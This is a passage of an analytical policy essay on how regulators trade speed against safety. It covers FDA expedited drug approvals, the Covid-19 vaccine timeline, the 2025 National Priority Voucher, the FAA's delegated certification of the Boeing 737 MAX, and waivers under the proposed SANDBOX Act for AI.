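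Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, studied all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings and FDA safety communications, which alert doctors and the public to a risk. HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* reports 123 such events over a median of 11.7 years, affecting 32% of the drugs. Only three were withdrawals. The table compares event rates between groups, adjusted for other features of the drugs.

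| Drug or review | Rate of safety events, relative to other drugs | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | 2.20 | 1.15 to 4.21 |
| Approval close to the review deadline | 1.90 | 1.19 to 3.05 |
| Review under 200 days | 0.46 | 0.24 to 0.87 |

Drugs given accelerated approval on surrogate measures had about twice the rate of safety events of other drugs, while drugs reviewed in under 200 days had a rate less than half that of other drugs. If the two effects simply multiply, a drug with both features has about the same rate as a drug with neither (2.20 × 0.46 ≈ 1.0). The result for deadlines lends some support to Carpenter's disputed finding, although the groups could still differ in ways the adjustment missed.

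Easy cases tend to get through review quickly, so the short review may not be what made these drugs safer. Safety events also vary greatly by disease. Fricker reports in the cancer news service ecancer that they affected 60% of psychiatric drugs but 21.4% of drugs for cancer and blood diseases. Downing and colleagues adjusted for the type of disease, but only imperfectly for how ill the patients were.

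The higher rate after accelerated approval may partly reflect closer study, because the FDA requires further trials of these drugs and trials reveal hazards. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs from 2011 to 2020, of which 36 later had a safety action, usually a new warning on the label. Safety actions affected 79% of the drugs that went on to regular approval and 55% of those that left the market. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if longer use and more trials uncovered more problems.

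Even so, the data available at approval tend to underestimate how much more harmful a new cancer drug is than its comparator, according to *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics*, which compares first and updated reports from the same trials. Later follow-up is therefore likely to make a drug look more harmful, as well as make the estimate more precise.

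Mostaghim, Gagne and Kesselheim (2017) counted safety changes to the labels of drugs approved between 1997 and 2014. Drugs from expedited pathways averaged 0.94 changes a year, 38% more than the 0.68 for other drugs. For boxed warnings and contraindications, the most serious changes, the expedited drugs' rate was 48% higher. CSPI (2026), a consumer group, cites the 38% figure as a warning against fast review.

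These figures can't show which kind of speed is riskier, because they pool drugs that had less evidence with drugs that only had a faster review. As in the studies of user fees, sicker patients and newer kinds of drug may also explain part of the difference. Label changes can also be minor. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, which covers drugs for rare diseases, likewise reports frequent safety updates after expedited approval, but few for severe problems. Most of those few strengthened a boxed warning that the drug already had.

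### How the Covid-19 vaccines came so fast

New vaccines often take about ten years to develop. Pfizer and BioNTech's Covid-19 vaccine took less than a year, and most of the time saved came from doing the usual work in a different order.

Drug firms normally test a vaccine in stages, and pause between them to study the results and decide whether to spend more. The first stage tests safety in a few dozen people, the second compares doses in hundreds, and the third tests protection in thousands. With the Covid-19 vaccines, firms prepared each stage before the previous one had finished. Pfizer and BioNTech used a single trial plan that ran from the early stages into the final one.

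Firms also built factories and made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The US government's programme, Operation Warp Speed, paid for much of this and committed well over $10 billion. Two of the six vaccines it backed never received authorisation in the United States, so some of the money went on products that Americans never used. The government accepted that loss to have doses of the successful vaccines ready.

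Regulators saved more time through rolling review. In an ordinary review, the regulator starts work after the firm sends a complete application. In a rolling review, the firm sends each part when it is ready, so reviewers can check the laboratory studies and the manufacturing data while the main trial is still running. They read the same material, but they have less left to read when the final results arrive. European and British regulators began reviewing the Pfizer vaccine this way in October 2020 and authorised it in December.

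Governments kept the large trials of Covid-19 vaccines. Pfizer's enrolled about 43,500 people and Moderna's about 30,400, and each compared its vaccine with a placebo. About 21,700 people received Pfizer's vaccine, so the trial had an 11% chance of missing a reaction that affects one person in 10,000. A trial that gave a drug to 1,000 people would have a 90% chance of missing a reaction that rare.

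The FDA accepted shorter follow-up for Covid-19 vaccines, asking for a median of two months after the last dose before an emergency authorisation, compared with about six months for a full licence. White House officials resisted the two-month condition, which made authorisation before the November 2020 election unlikely, but the FDA published it. After authorisation, many volunteers in the placebo groups chose to be vaccinated, so researchers lost much of the long-term comparison.

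Trials still missed rare hazards. In April 2021 American regulators paused Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after finding six cases of a dangerous clotting disorder among 6.8 million doses. The risk was too rare for any trial of ordinary size to establish, but the monitoring system detected it within weeks, which limited the harm.

The Covid-19 vaccines also benefited from conditions that regulators can't recreate. The virus was spreading so quickly that Pfizer's trial recorded its 170 cases within months, while a trial for a rare disease might take years to record enough cases. Scientists had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and developing the vaccine technology. The money, the urgent attention of regulators and the large number of infections make this an unusually favourable case, though overlapping stages and rolling review can work without them.

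### The National Priority Voucher

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, announced a programme that would apply some of these methods to selected drugs. The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher gives a firm a target review time of one to two months, instead of the usual six to ten. A drug must serve at least one of the five national priorities listed in FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*: responding to a public health crisis, offering an innovative therapy, meeting a large unmet medical need, moving production to the United States, or making medicine more affordable.

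A firm applies with a 350-word statement, and officials can also nominate a drug. The FDA says in a fact sheet that it considers a drug's likely effect on public health, how complete the results are, its known risks and whether staff are available. CSPI complains that the agency published its selection considerations only in January 2026, after it had chosen 18 of the eventual 22 drugs. The group found no stated reason for 13 of the choices. Ten of the drugs belonged to companies that had made pricing deals with the White House.

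Production and price have no bearing on whether a drug is safe or how quickly someone can check it. Brookings says that a faster review does not pay for a factory or oblige a firm to cut its prices, and that the programme had no binding way to enforce pledges to do either. Yet a voucher is valuable: Makary valued it at $100 million or more, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026), while Brookings estimated less than $70 million.

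Part of the promised speed depends on when FDA starts counting. FDA's *FAQs* tell firms to send manufacturing data and a draft label at least 60 days before the full application, or 120 days if the agency may need to inspect a foreign site. The agency then does a shortened check that the application is complete before starting the review, which takes one to two months. Brookings expected the whole process to take 120 to 150 days.

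CSPI's figures for the first seven approvals allow a rough comparison. They count time from the announcement of the voucher, not from the application, so they don't measure review time directly.

| Drug and use | Days from voucher to approval | Other expedited programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Bizengri, bile duct cancer | 3 | Breakthrough therapy, priority review |
| Augmentin XR, antibiotic | 54 | None |
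| Tecvayli with another drug, multiple myeloma | 80 | Breakthrough therapy, priority review |
| Hernexeos, lung cancer | 112 | Breakthrough therapy, priority review, accelerated approval |
| Wegovy at a higher dose, obesity | 133 | None |
| Foundayo, obesity | 146 | None |
| Otarmeni, genetic hearing loss | 189 | Fast track, accelerated approval |

The average is 102 days, or 119 without Bizengri, whose voucher came too late to save much time. The first approval, Augmentin XR, was an easy test of a fast review because American patients had already used the antibiotic for years. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs by November 2026, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual. Nine remained in the programme. CSPI lists another, bitopertin for a rare blood disorder, as not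 approved.

### What the staff objected to, and how the agency replied

*FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press report, cites seven current or recently departed FDA employees who described confusion and alarm. Their most specific complaint was about Foundayo, Eli Lilly's obesity pill. Lilly asked the agency to do its usual 60-day completeness check in one week, and they agreed on two weeks. One person said key data on the drug's chemistry seemed to be missing, and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound.

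Staff also questioned who was making the decisions. Perrone reports that senior officials voted on approvals in a committee, while the scientists who had reviewed the data had no vote. Two senior officials declined to sign approvals because they doubted that the programme was legal. Richard Pazdur, who briefly led the FDA's drug centre, told Reuters that he left because leaders disregarded reviewers' concerns (*Some drugmakers quietly concerned about legal risk with speedy FDA review program*).

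The FDA gave a different account in a March 2026 letter, described in Inside Health Policy's *Auchincloss Calls FDA Voucher Program 'Illegal,' Warns Of Political Pressure* (2026). It said that career scientists did the main analysis, the committee of senior officials only made a recommendation, and the head of the relevant centre decided. Voucher drugs had to meet the same standards as others, according to the letter, and reviewers could take more time if they needed it. The agency also said its general powers to protect public health allowed it to set priorities. The letter came two months after Perrone's report, so the rules may have become clearer in between, but a written procedure doesn't show how freely staff could disagree.

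Some evidence supports the promise of extra time. In January 2026 Reuters reported that reviewers had delayed bitopertin by two weeks over doubts about its trial data and its potential for abuse, and Tzield, a diabetes drug, by more than a month after reports of serious reactions, including a death. Holly Fernandez Lynch, a health policy professor and a critic of the programme, called their willingness to wait "a very good sign". CSPI cites later news reports that Tzield's maker asked to leave the programme because a political appointee had interfered in the review.

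The FDA has reviewed a few drugs within one to two months, including the HIV drug indinavir, which it approved in 42 days in 1996. Those were exceptional drugs on which the agency could concentrate its staff. Aaron Kesselheim, a co-author of the cancer and labelling studies above and one of the advisers who resigned over aducanumab, was wrong to tell Perrone that reviews this fast had no scientific precedent, but he had better grounds for doubting that the agency had the resources to do them routinely.

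### A faster queue without more reviewers

The voucher is meant to organise the work better, with firms sending data early, reviewers talking to them more often, and the standard for approval staying the same. Makary said it would cut "idle time", and Lilly's research chief, Dan Skovronsky, told Reuters that it moved important drugs to the front of the queue without cutting corners. The FDA can also grant a voucher drug accelerated approval, in which case the short review also relies on less evidence. According to the FDA (2026), it approved Hernexeos this way 44 days after filing, based on evidence that tumours had shrunk in 76% of patients.

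Concentrating staff on one application at a time can save time without adding staff. Suppose a team has four applications that each need three months of its full effort. If the team divides its time equally among them, all four finish after 12 months. If it takes them one at a time, they finish after three, six, nine and 12 months, and nobody waits longer than before. The example assumes that the whole team can usefully work on one drug and that no new application jumps the queue, but each new voucher lets one do so. CSPI cites a report that the FDA's dermatology staff had to work exclusively on bitopertin for a time, which must have delayed their other reviews.

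The agency was also losing reviewers, whereas Operation Warp Speed had brought a great deal of new money. About 20% of the drug centre's staff left in the year before Perrone's report, while a pilot that began with a limit of five drugs grew to 18. In November 2026 the FDA still had more than 1,000 vacancies (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). With fewer people, the agency could meet the targets by delaying other drugs or by checking less. The shortened check on Foundayo suggests that it sometimes checked less. The voucher is therefore best described as a reorganised review that had too little capacity and, for some drugs, required less evidence.

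It is also unclear how much the vouchers added. At least nine of the 22 drugs were already in another special programme. McGovern reports that two of the drugs approved since Makary left in May 2026 never went before the committee of senior officials. One of them, the pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib, took about as long as other breakthrough cancer drugs under the FDA's existing arrangements. Pazdur argued that an agency should look for changes it can make to the review process, not simply promise approval in two or three months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan*.

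The FDA has awarded no vouchers since Makary left. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme. The health department denies this and says the pilot continues while officials study comments from a June hearing. *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that the committee has stopped meeting and that career scientists again control the timing of the nine remaining reviews.

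Evidence on safety will take much longer. Among the drugs in Downing's study that had a safety event, the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. The oldest voucher approval is one year old. If the 12 approved drugs had the same risk as the drugs in that study, about four would have a safety event within about a decade. With so few drugs, even twice that number could be due to chance.

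## Delegated aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Drug reviewers may be rushed, but they work for the government, whereas the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of its safety review to the manufacturer's own employees. Delegation has long allowed a small agency to keep up with a large industry. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators had to determine whether it had allowed a dangerous design to be approved.

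### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) describes the approvals an airliner needs. The FAA grants a type certificate for the design after engineering reviews, inspections and tests. A production certificate covers the factory. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

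A firm that modifies an existing aircraft can apply for an amended type certificate, and the review then focuses on what has changed. This avoids repeating old work, but it can also mean that nobody re-examines the whole aircraft when new technology is added to an old design. The 737 was first certified in 1967, and the MAX was its 12th derivative, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020).

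For decades the FAA appointed individual designees, mostly engineers employed by manufacturers, who reported their findings to FAA engineers. It has also delegated work to organisations in various forms since 1956, according to the Department of Transportation (DOT) Office of Inspector General (2015). In 2005 the FAA created a single scheme for these organisations, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), and by November 2009 they all had to use it.

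Under an ODA, the FAA authorises a company to run a unit of its own employees who act for the agency. When Boeing developed the MAX, it picked and paid the members of its unit, who reported to Boeing managers. An FAA office of roughly 40 people oversaw the unit's members, who numbered about 1,500. The FAA supervised suppliers even less closely. In fiscal year 2014 it oversaw only 4% of the suppliers' staff who did certification work for it.

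The FAA issues the type certificate itself and decides on exemptions and on special conditions for unusual features. It divides the remaining work project by project. The manufacturer writes certification plans, which each list the rules that apply to part of the design and the evidence that will show compliance. The FAA then chooses which plans to review and which to leave to the company's unit, and it can change these choices during the project.

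Daniel Elwell, the FAA's acting head, told the Senate in March 2019 that without delegation the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Manufacturers also employ many of the engineers who best understand a new system, and the government would struggle to hire equally qualified people. European regulators rely on approved design organisations for similar reasons.

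### Congress asks for more delegation

The FAA Modernization and Reform Act of 2012 required the FAA to review its certification process with industry and to look for ways to streamline it and make better use of delegation. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 went further, directing the agency to reduce delays, in part by fully using its powers to delegate, and to measure its progress. President Trump signed it on 5 October 2018, 24 days before the first MAX crash.

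The 2018 law can't have affected the MAX's certification, which the FAA had finished 19 months earlier. The 2012 law might have, since Boeing had applied for the plane's amended certificate only weeks before Congress passed that law. But the FAA was already delegating more because it was short of staff, so the law's effect is hard to isolate.

### Why Boeing wanted a familiar aircraft

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with engines that burned much less fuel. American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, ordered Airbus jets the following summer. Boeing dropped its idea of an all-new aircraft and put new engines on the 737, a cheaper and quicker option.

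Airlines also wanted to avoid retraining their pilots. If the FAA decided that the MAX handled enough like the previous 737, pilots could switch to it after a short computer course, without training in a flight simulator. Anything that made the MAX seem new could therefore hurt its sales. Boeing made avoiding simulator training a goal of the programme and promised Southwest Airlines a rebate of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required it.

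*Delegated to Boeing*, a press account, reports that the MAX was nine months behind the A320neo and that FAA managers prodded their technical experts to speed up the certification.

### MCAS and the change that widened its authority

The new engines were larger than the old ones, so Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wing. In certain steep manoeuvres, they made the nose rise too easily. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

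MCAS originally worked only at high speed, and only when sensors showed both a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and a strong acceleration force. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In early 2016, test flights showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, removed the acceleration condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again after the pilots corrected it.

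The same change made the sensor design much more dangerous. The MAX has two vanes that measure angle of attack, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Before the change, MCAS also needed the acceleration signal, so a broken vane alone could not trigger it. After the change, one broken vane could cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, close to the ground.

Boeing accepted this because it had rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". FAA rules forbid a design in which any single failure can be catastrophic, so a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out relying on one vane. In choosing the lower rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had judged the result catastrophic. According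 to the House committee's final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this result, and the company did not pass it on to the agency.

### How the FAA's picture went out of date

Insurance Journal (2020) reports that Boeing mentioned MCAS to FAA officials in meetings in 2012 and 2013 but concentrated on the engines and other larger changes. In 2013 Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and training. They proposed describing it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, and a member of the ODA unit agreed.

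After the 2016 change, Boeing did not submit certification documents describing the new version, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021). Courthouse News reports that government staff involved in flight tests knew of the change, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. Those engineers needed the information to judge the safety assessment.

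Over the same period, the FAA delegated more of the certification work to Boeing. According to a timeline the DOT Office of Inspector General published in June 2020, the agency at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans (32%), and by late 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91 (87%). Regulators normally delegate more as a project matures, because they learn which parts of the design are routine. But MCAS became more hazardous late in the project, after the FAA had formed its view of the system.

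The FAA kept the decision on pilot training for itself, but Boeing misled it about that too. In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot asked FAA training officials to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed, believing it worked only in rare high-speed conditions. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived those officials about the wider range of conditions in which MCAS could operate. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, the chief technical pilot, and a jury acquitted him.

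The FAA granted the amended certificate on 8 March 2017.

### The crashes

On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 189 people aboard. A faulty vane had triggered MCAS more than 20 times while the pilots fought to keep the nose up. The FAA told pilots to use an existing emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix.

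On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa after another false reading, killing 157 people. Regulators abroad grounded the fleet, and the FAA followed three days after the crash. American carriers could not fly the MAX again for 20 months.

### What the inquiries blamed

In their final report, the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed both Boeing and the FAA. They described faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness by its managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". They also described FAA managers siding with Boeing against the agency's own specialists, for example over protecting the rudder cables from engine debris.

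The DOT Office of Inspector General concluded in February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the process had still produced a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. FAA guidance did not adequately cover new technology in old aircraft, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The ODA unit's structure did not make its members independent enough, and the same engineer sometimes worked on a design and then approved it, as Dowling (2021) reports in *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process*. The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but two remain open, including one to update the rule on modified aircraft.

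Senior Republicans on the House committee drew a milder conclusion from the inspector general's earlier timeline. In a statement carried by AJOT, they argued that the FAA had followed its process and that the assumptions behind its decisions needed another look. This is compatible with the harsher reading, because if everyone followed the rules and the FAA still didn't understand a system that could crash the aircraft, the rules were inadequate.

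The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested how pilots would respond to MCAS alone, without the other warnings that a failed vane sets off. Indonesian investigators also listed poor maintenance and a badly calibrated replacement vane among the causes of the Lion Air crash.

The Senate Commerce Committee's staff found that Boeing had improperly influenced simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure, even while the FAA was deciding, under close public attention, whether the MAX could return to service. The FAA replied that the staff's report contained unsubstantiated allegations.

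### Was delegation itself at fault?

Several facts count against delegation. Members of Boeing's unit knew about the ten-second response and the plan to play down MCAS but did not tell the FAA about either, although they had a duty to the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey that House investigators obtained, 39% of the unit members who responded said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Boeing later paid $1.21 million to settle two cases involving alleged pressure on unit members, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The settlement was little more than the rebate Boeing had promised Southwest on a single aircraft.

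Defenders of delegation point to its safety record. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no large US passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person, although company employees had made many of the safety findings on the airlines' aircraft. An expert committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in 2020 that the system was effective and that the FAA should keep delegating.

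The safety record of American airlines is weaker evidence for delegation than it looks. Good pilots, maintenance and air traffic control also prevent crashes, and a count of American airline accidents leaves out both MAX crashes because they happened abroad. Certification had also failed before, with the Boeing 787. The FAA grounded it in 2013 after its lithium-ion batteries overheated and one caught fire. The National Transportation Safety Board later blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing. Still, critics who want to abolish delegation have to explain why hundreds of delegated approvals have caused no known disaster.

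The decisions that the FAA did not delegate provide a better defence of delegation. FAA officials decided on pilot training themselves, and Boeing's concealment misled them too. FAA managers also let the fleet keep flying after the first crash. A regulator that keeps a decision but depends on the firm for the facts can be just as wrong as a delegate.

But concealment was easier because the FAA did so little of the technical work. If its engineers had kept the flight-control assessment and insisted on current documents, they would have had to ask what MCAS could now do. They might still have accepted Boeing's assumption about pilots, which was consistent with FAA guidance at the time. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities similarly found that extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA is properly engaged, but that on the MAX the agency knew too little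 about MCAS to assess Boeing's work independently.

The FAA's limited engineering expertise was part of the problem. Its engineers in the Boeing office had to certify aircraft and supervise the unit at the same time. In 2021 the inspector general found that the agency was still struggling with limited engineering resources, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). Delegation can worsen such a shortage, because engineers who no longer do the analysis themselves gradually lose the ability to challenge it.

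In the review-time model, safety depends heavily on whether delegates report the faults they find. Suppose they replace the regulator's testers in the starting case and triple the testing effort, so that they find a serious fault in ten days on average instead of 30. After 69 days, the chance that they have missed an existing fault is one in a thousand. If they report everything they find, the chance of clearing a faulty product falls from 1% to 0.01%. If they report nine in ten of the serious faults they find, the chance is 1% again, so the extra testing has not improved safety. If they report seven in ten, it is 3%. The numbers are illustrative, but more testing can't make up for faults that testers find and don't report.

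Delegation was therefore one cause of the MAX failure, but it was not sufficient on its own. Boeing also had a commercial reason to hide what was new in the design, and the FAA had too few staff to notice.

### The 2020 reform law

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which repealed the 2018 provisions that had pressed the FAA to delegate fully and cut delays. Manufacturers still choose the members of their ODA units, but the FAA must now approve them, and it assigns its own advisers to work with them. The Act makes it unlawful to put undue pressure on unit members or give them conflicting duties, and increases the penalties.

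The law also addresses the specific failures on the MAX by requiring applicants to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the aircraft's controls without the pilot. The FAA must review and validate the assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on a critical feature of an airliner. Under that rule, FAA staff would have had to examine the assumption that pilots could handle a runaway MCAS within seconds.

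Another provision barred the FAA from certifying an airliner after 27 December 2022 unless the aircraft had a modern crew-alerting system, which sorts warnings by urgency and tells pilots what to deal with first. The 737 has an older system, and Boeing was still seeking approval for the smallest and largest MAX models, the MAX 7 and MAX 10. If Boeing missed the deadline, it would have to redesign their cockpit alerts.

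As the date approached, Boeing argued that pilots who moved between MAX models would be safer with the same alerts in all of them. Relatives of the crash victims opposed any exemption. In December 2022 Congress limited the rule to aircraft whose makers had applied on or after 27 December 2020, which exempted both models. In exchange, Congress required two improvements across the MAX fleet, which the FAA describes in *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025). One is a synthetic angle-of-attack system, which further checks the two vanes. The other lets pilots switch off false stall and overspeed warnings.

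The compromise was better than it first appeared because, although it gave up a complete modern alerting system, it removed a reason to rush two reviews. In 2023 Boeing found that the MAX's engine anti-ice system could overheat the engine inlet and damage the structure around it. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 were already carrying passengers with this fault. The FAA approved the MAX 7 only on 3 August 2026, after Boeing had redesigned the system. The FAA (2026) also did or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts, instead of leaving it all to Boeing's unit.

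The MAX 10 followed on 20 October 2026, after nearly 1,000 test flights. According to Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, it is the first airliner that the FAA has certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. The deadlines for the rest of the fleet run from its approval. New MAX aircraft must have the two improvements from October 2027 and existing ones by October 2029, more than ten years after the Ethiopian crash. The wait for the MAX 10 therefore delayed safety improvements for passengers on the older models, which Congress could have avoided by setting fixed dates.

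### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 shortly after take-off, but nobody died. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and put it back without the four bolts that should have held it. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's training, instructions and supervision, and also criticised the FAA's oversight.

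This was a production fault, so it isn't evidence about the design review. But it is relevant to delegation, because the FAA had taken over the final approval of every new MAX in 2019. Government inspectors, not Boeing's unit, had issued the aircraft's airworthiness certificate a few months earlier. They could not see the missing bolts behind the finished cabin wall, and Boeing had kept no record of the work. Taking back a final check does little good if the check can't reveal hazards that arose earlier.

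The FAA responded by capping MAX production at 38 aircraft a month and putting more inspectors in the factories. In October 2024 the DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) found that weaknesses in the FAA's oversight still limited its ability to identify and resolve Boeing's production problems, and that the agency still struggled with complaints of undue pressure. Also in 2024, an expert panel required by the 2020 law found that Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit to protect members from interference, but that managers could still retaliate against them. Fortune (2025) reports that the FAA later sought $3.1 million in fines for alleged safety violations between September 2023 and February 2024.

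### What the FAA has given back

In 2022 the FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the 787 because of production faults. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's ODA for three years. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for the MAX and the 787 in alternating weeks. The FAA (2026) found that the two sets of inspections gave comparable results over eight months, and it returned full authority to Boeing on 20 July 2026. By then it had raised the limit on MAX production to 47 a month, according to Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*.

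The decision covers the final check on each aircraft. As Airways points out, it does not let Boeing approve its own designs. The FAA reasonably argues that inspectors who no longer have to sign off finished jets can spend more time on the factory floor, where they are more likely to catch something like a missing bolt.

Alternating weeks was a good idea because it tested Boeing's inspectors against the government's before the FAA relied on them. But the test was easy to pass. Boeing's staff had good reason to be careful, since they knew which weeks were theirs and that the FAA would compare the results. The FAA and Boeing also inspected different aircraft. If both had inspected some of the same ones without seeing each other's results, the comparison would have shown which defects each side missed.

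### When a regulator can trust delegated findings

Delegation is safest for work such as measuring the strength of a seat, where the method is well established and a mistake would be easy to detect. A regulator should keep responsibility for findings on new features whose failure could kill people, and on the assumptions about human behaviour that a firm uses to rate the danger. It should also take back responsibility for a delegated finding when the hazard grows. If expanding the role of MCAS had automatically returned the system's safety assessment to the FAA, government engineers would have seen the 2.5-degree version about a year before they approved the aircraft.

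The firm must report such changes to the people who are judging the system, not just to others at the agency, as happened with the FAA's flight-test staff. The regulator then needs engineers who could do the analysis themselves, or it will miss the significance of what the firm reports.

Delegates need a manager who isn't responsible for the product's schedule, a way to contact the regulator directly, and protection if they use it. They should not approve their own designs. European rules, for example, require an independent check inside the design organisation. Penalties for interfering with delegates have to be large compared with what the firm would lose from an unwelcome finding, and $1.21 million was plainly too small.

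Even honest delegates make mistakes, so the regulator has to repeat some of their work. Random checks reveal general carelessness, but an audit of one finding in ten has only a 10% chance of including a particular critical finding. The regulator should therefore also check any finding where a single error could be catastrophic, and be ready to withdraw the delegation if its results differ from the delegate's.

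Developers of frontier models already run most of the safety tests on their own models, usually without staff who owe a legal duty to a regulator. Their findings would deserve more trust if outside evaluators could repeat the most important tests, and if a model went back for review after any change that made it more capable or gave it more freedom to act.

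## AI sandboxes and waivers from existing rules

A regulatory sandbox can lift some rules during a supervised test, whereas delegation changes who checks a product against the rules. If a sandbox only gives firms advice, the law still applies in full and firms learn sooner how to comply, so the sandbox can reduce needless delay with little loss of safety. If the sandbox lifts a rule, customers lose whatever protection the rule gave them, and their safety depends on the conditions that replace it.

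Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first well-known sandbox for financial firms in 2016 and now runs advisory schemes for AI. In its AI Live Testing programme, firms test AI services in real-world conditions with the regulator's support. The FCA's AI Lab also includes a Supercharged Sandbox, run with the chipmaker Nvidia. The most ambitious plan to lift rules is a bill in the US Senate.

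### How the SANDBOX Act would grant waivers

Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act in September 2025. It would put the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in charge of a programme that waives federal rules for firms using AI.

A firm could ask for a waiver from almost any federal agency rule, including guidance and lists of frequently asked questions, but not from a statute. The rule does not have to be about AI, and AI can be a small part of the product. For example, a trucking company that uses AI to watch its drivers for signs of fatigue could ask for a waiver from the limit on driving hours.

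The firm would have to describe the foreseeable risks and explain why the benefits outweigh them. Greater efficiency in the firm's own business counts as a benefit. Risk is defined more narrowly. A health and safety risk must be "likely" to cause injury, death or serious illness, so an agency might struggle to refuse a waiver over a 1% chance of killing many people. Economic damage means tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets, which seems to exclude lost savings unless the firm also acted unfairly or deceptively.

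The director would have 14 days to send the application to each agency whose rules would be affected. The agency would then have 90 days to decide, and could request one 30-day extension. To refuse, it would have to explain how the waiver could cause harm, how likely the harm is, and why a partial or modified waiver would not solve the problem. If the agency recommended changes, the firm would have 60 days to make them, and the agency would then have up to 60 more days to review the application again.

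A firm could appeal a refusal to the director, who would have 60 days to decide and could approve the waiver over the agency's objection. The bill creates no such appeal for people who object to an approval. The director could also help firms complete their applications and could propose waivers unprompted. Any firm that met the conditions could use these proposed waivers once they were granted. The same office would therefore promote the programme, help firms apply and decide their appeals.

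A waiver would last two years, and the firm could renew it four times, for a total of ten years. The director would have to grant each renewal unless circumstances had materially changed or the firm was breaking its written agreement with the government. The director could revoke a waiver only for breach of the agreement, after giving the firm at least 30 days to fix the breach. The bill gives no one the power to suspend a waiver immediately if the product turns out to be dangerous.

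Firms would have to report harmful incidents within 72 hours. They would also report on risks, incidents and benefits 40 days into the waiver, again soon after the halfway point, and again shortly before the end. Customers would keep their existing rights to sue for damages, but agencies could not punish a firm for breaking a waived rule while it kept to its agreement. Many American courts treat the breach of a safety rule as evidence of negligence, so waiving the rule could make a customer's claim harder to win.

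### The yearly list of rules to repeal

Each spring, the director would send Congress a list of rules to amend or repeal because firms had operated safely without them. Congress could then vote under an accelerated procedure, with two hours of debate in the House. The list would also have to include every rule for which an agency had refused a waiver, even with good reason, and explain why Congress should amend or repeal each one.

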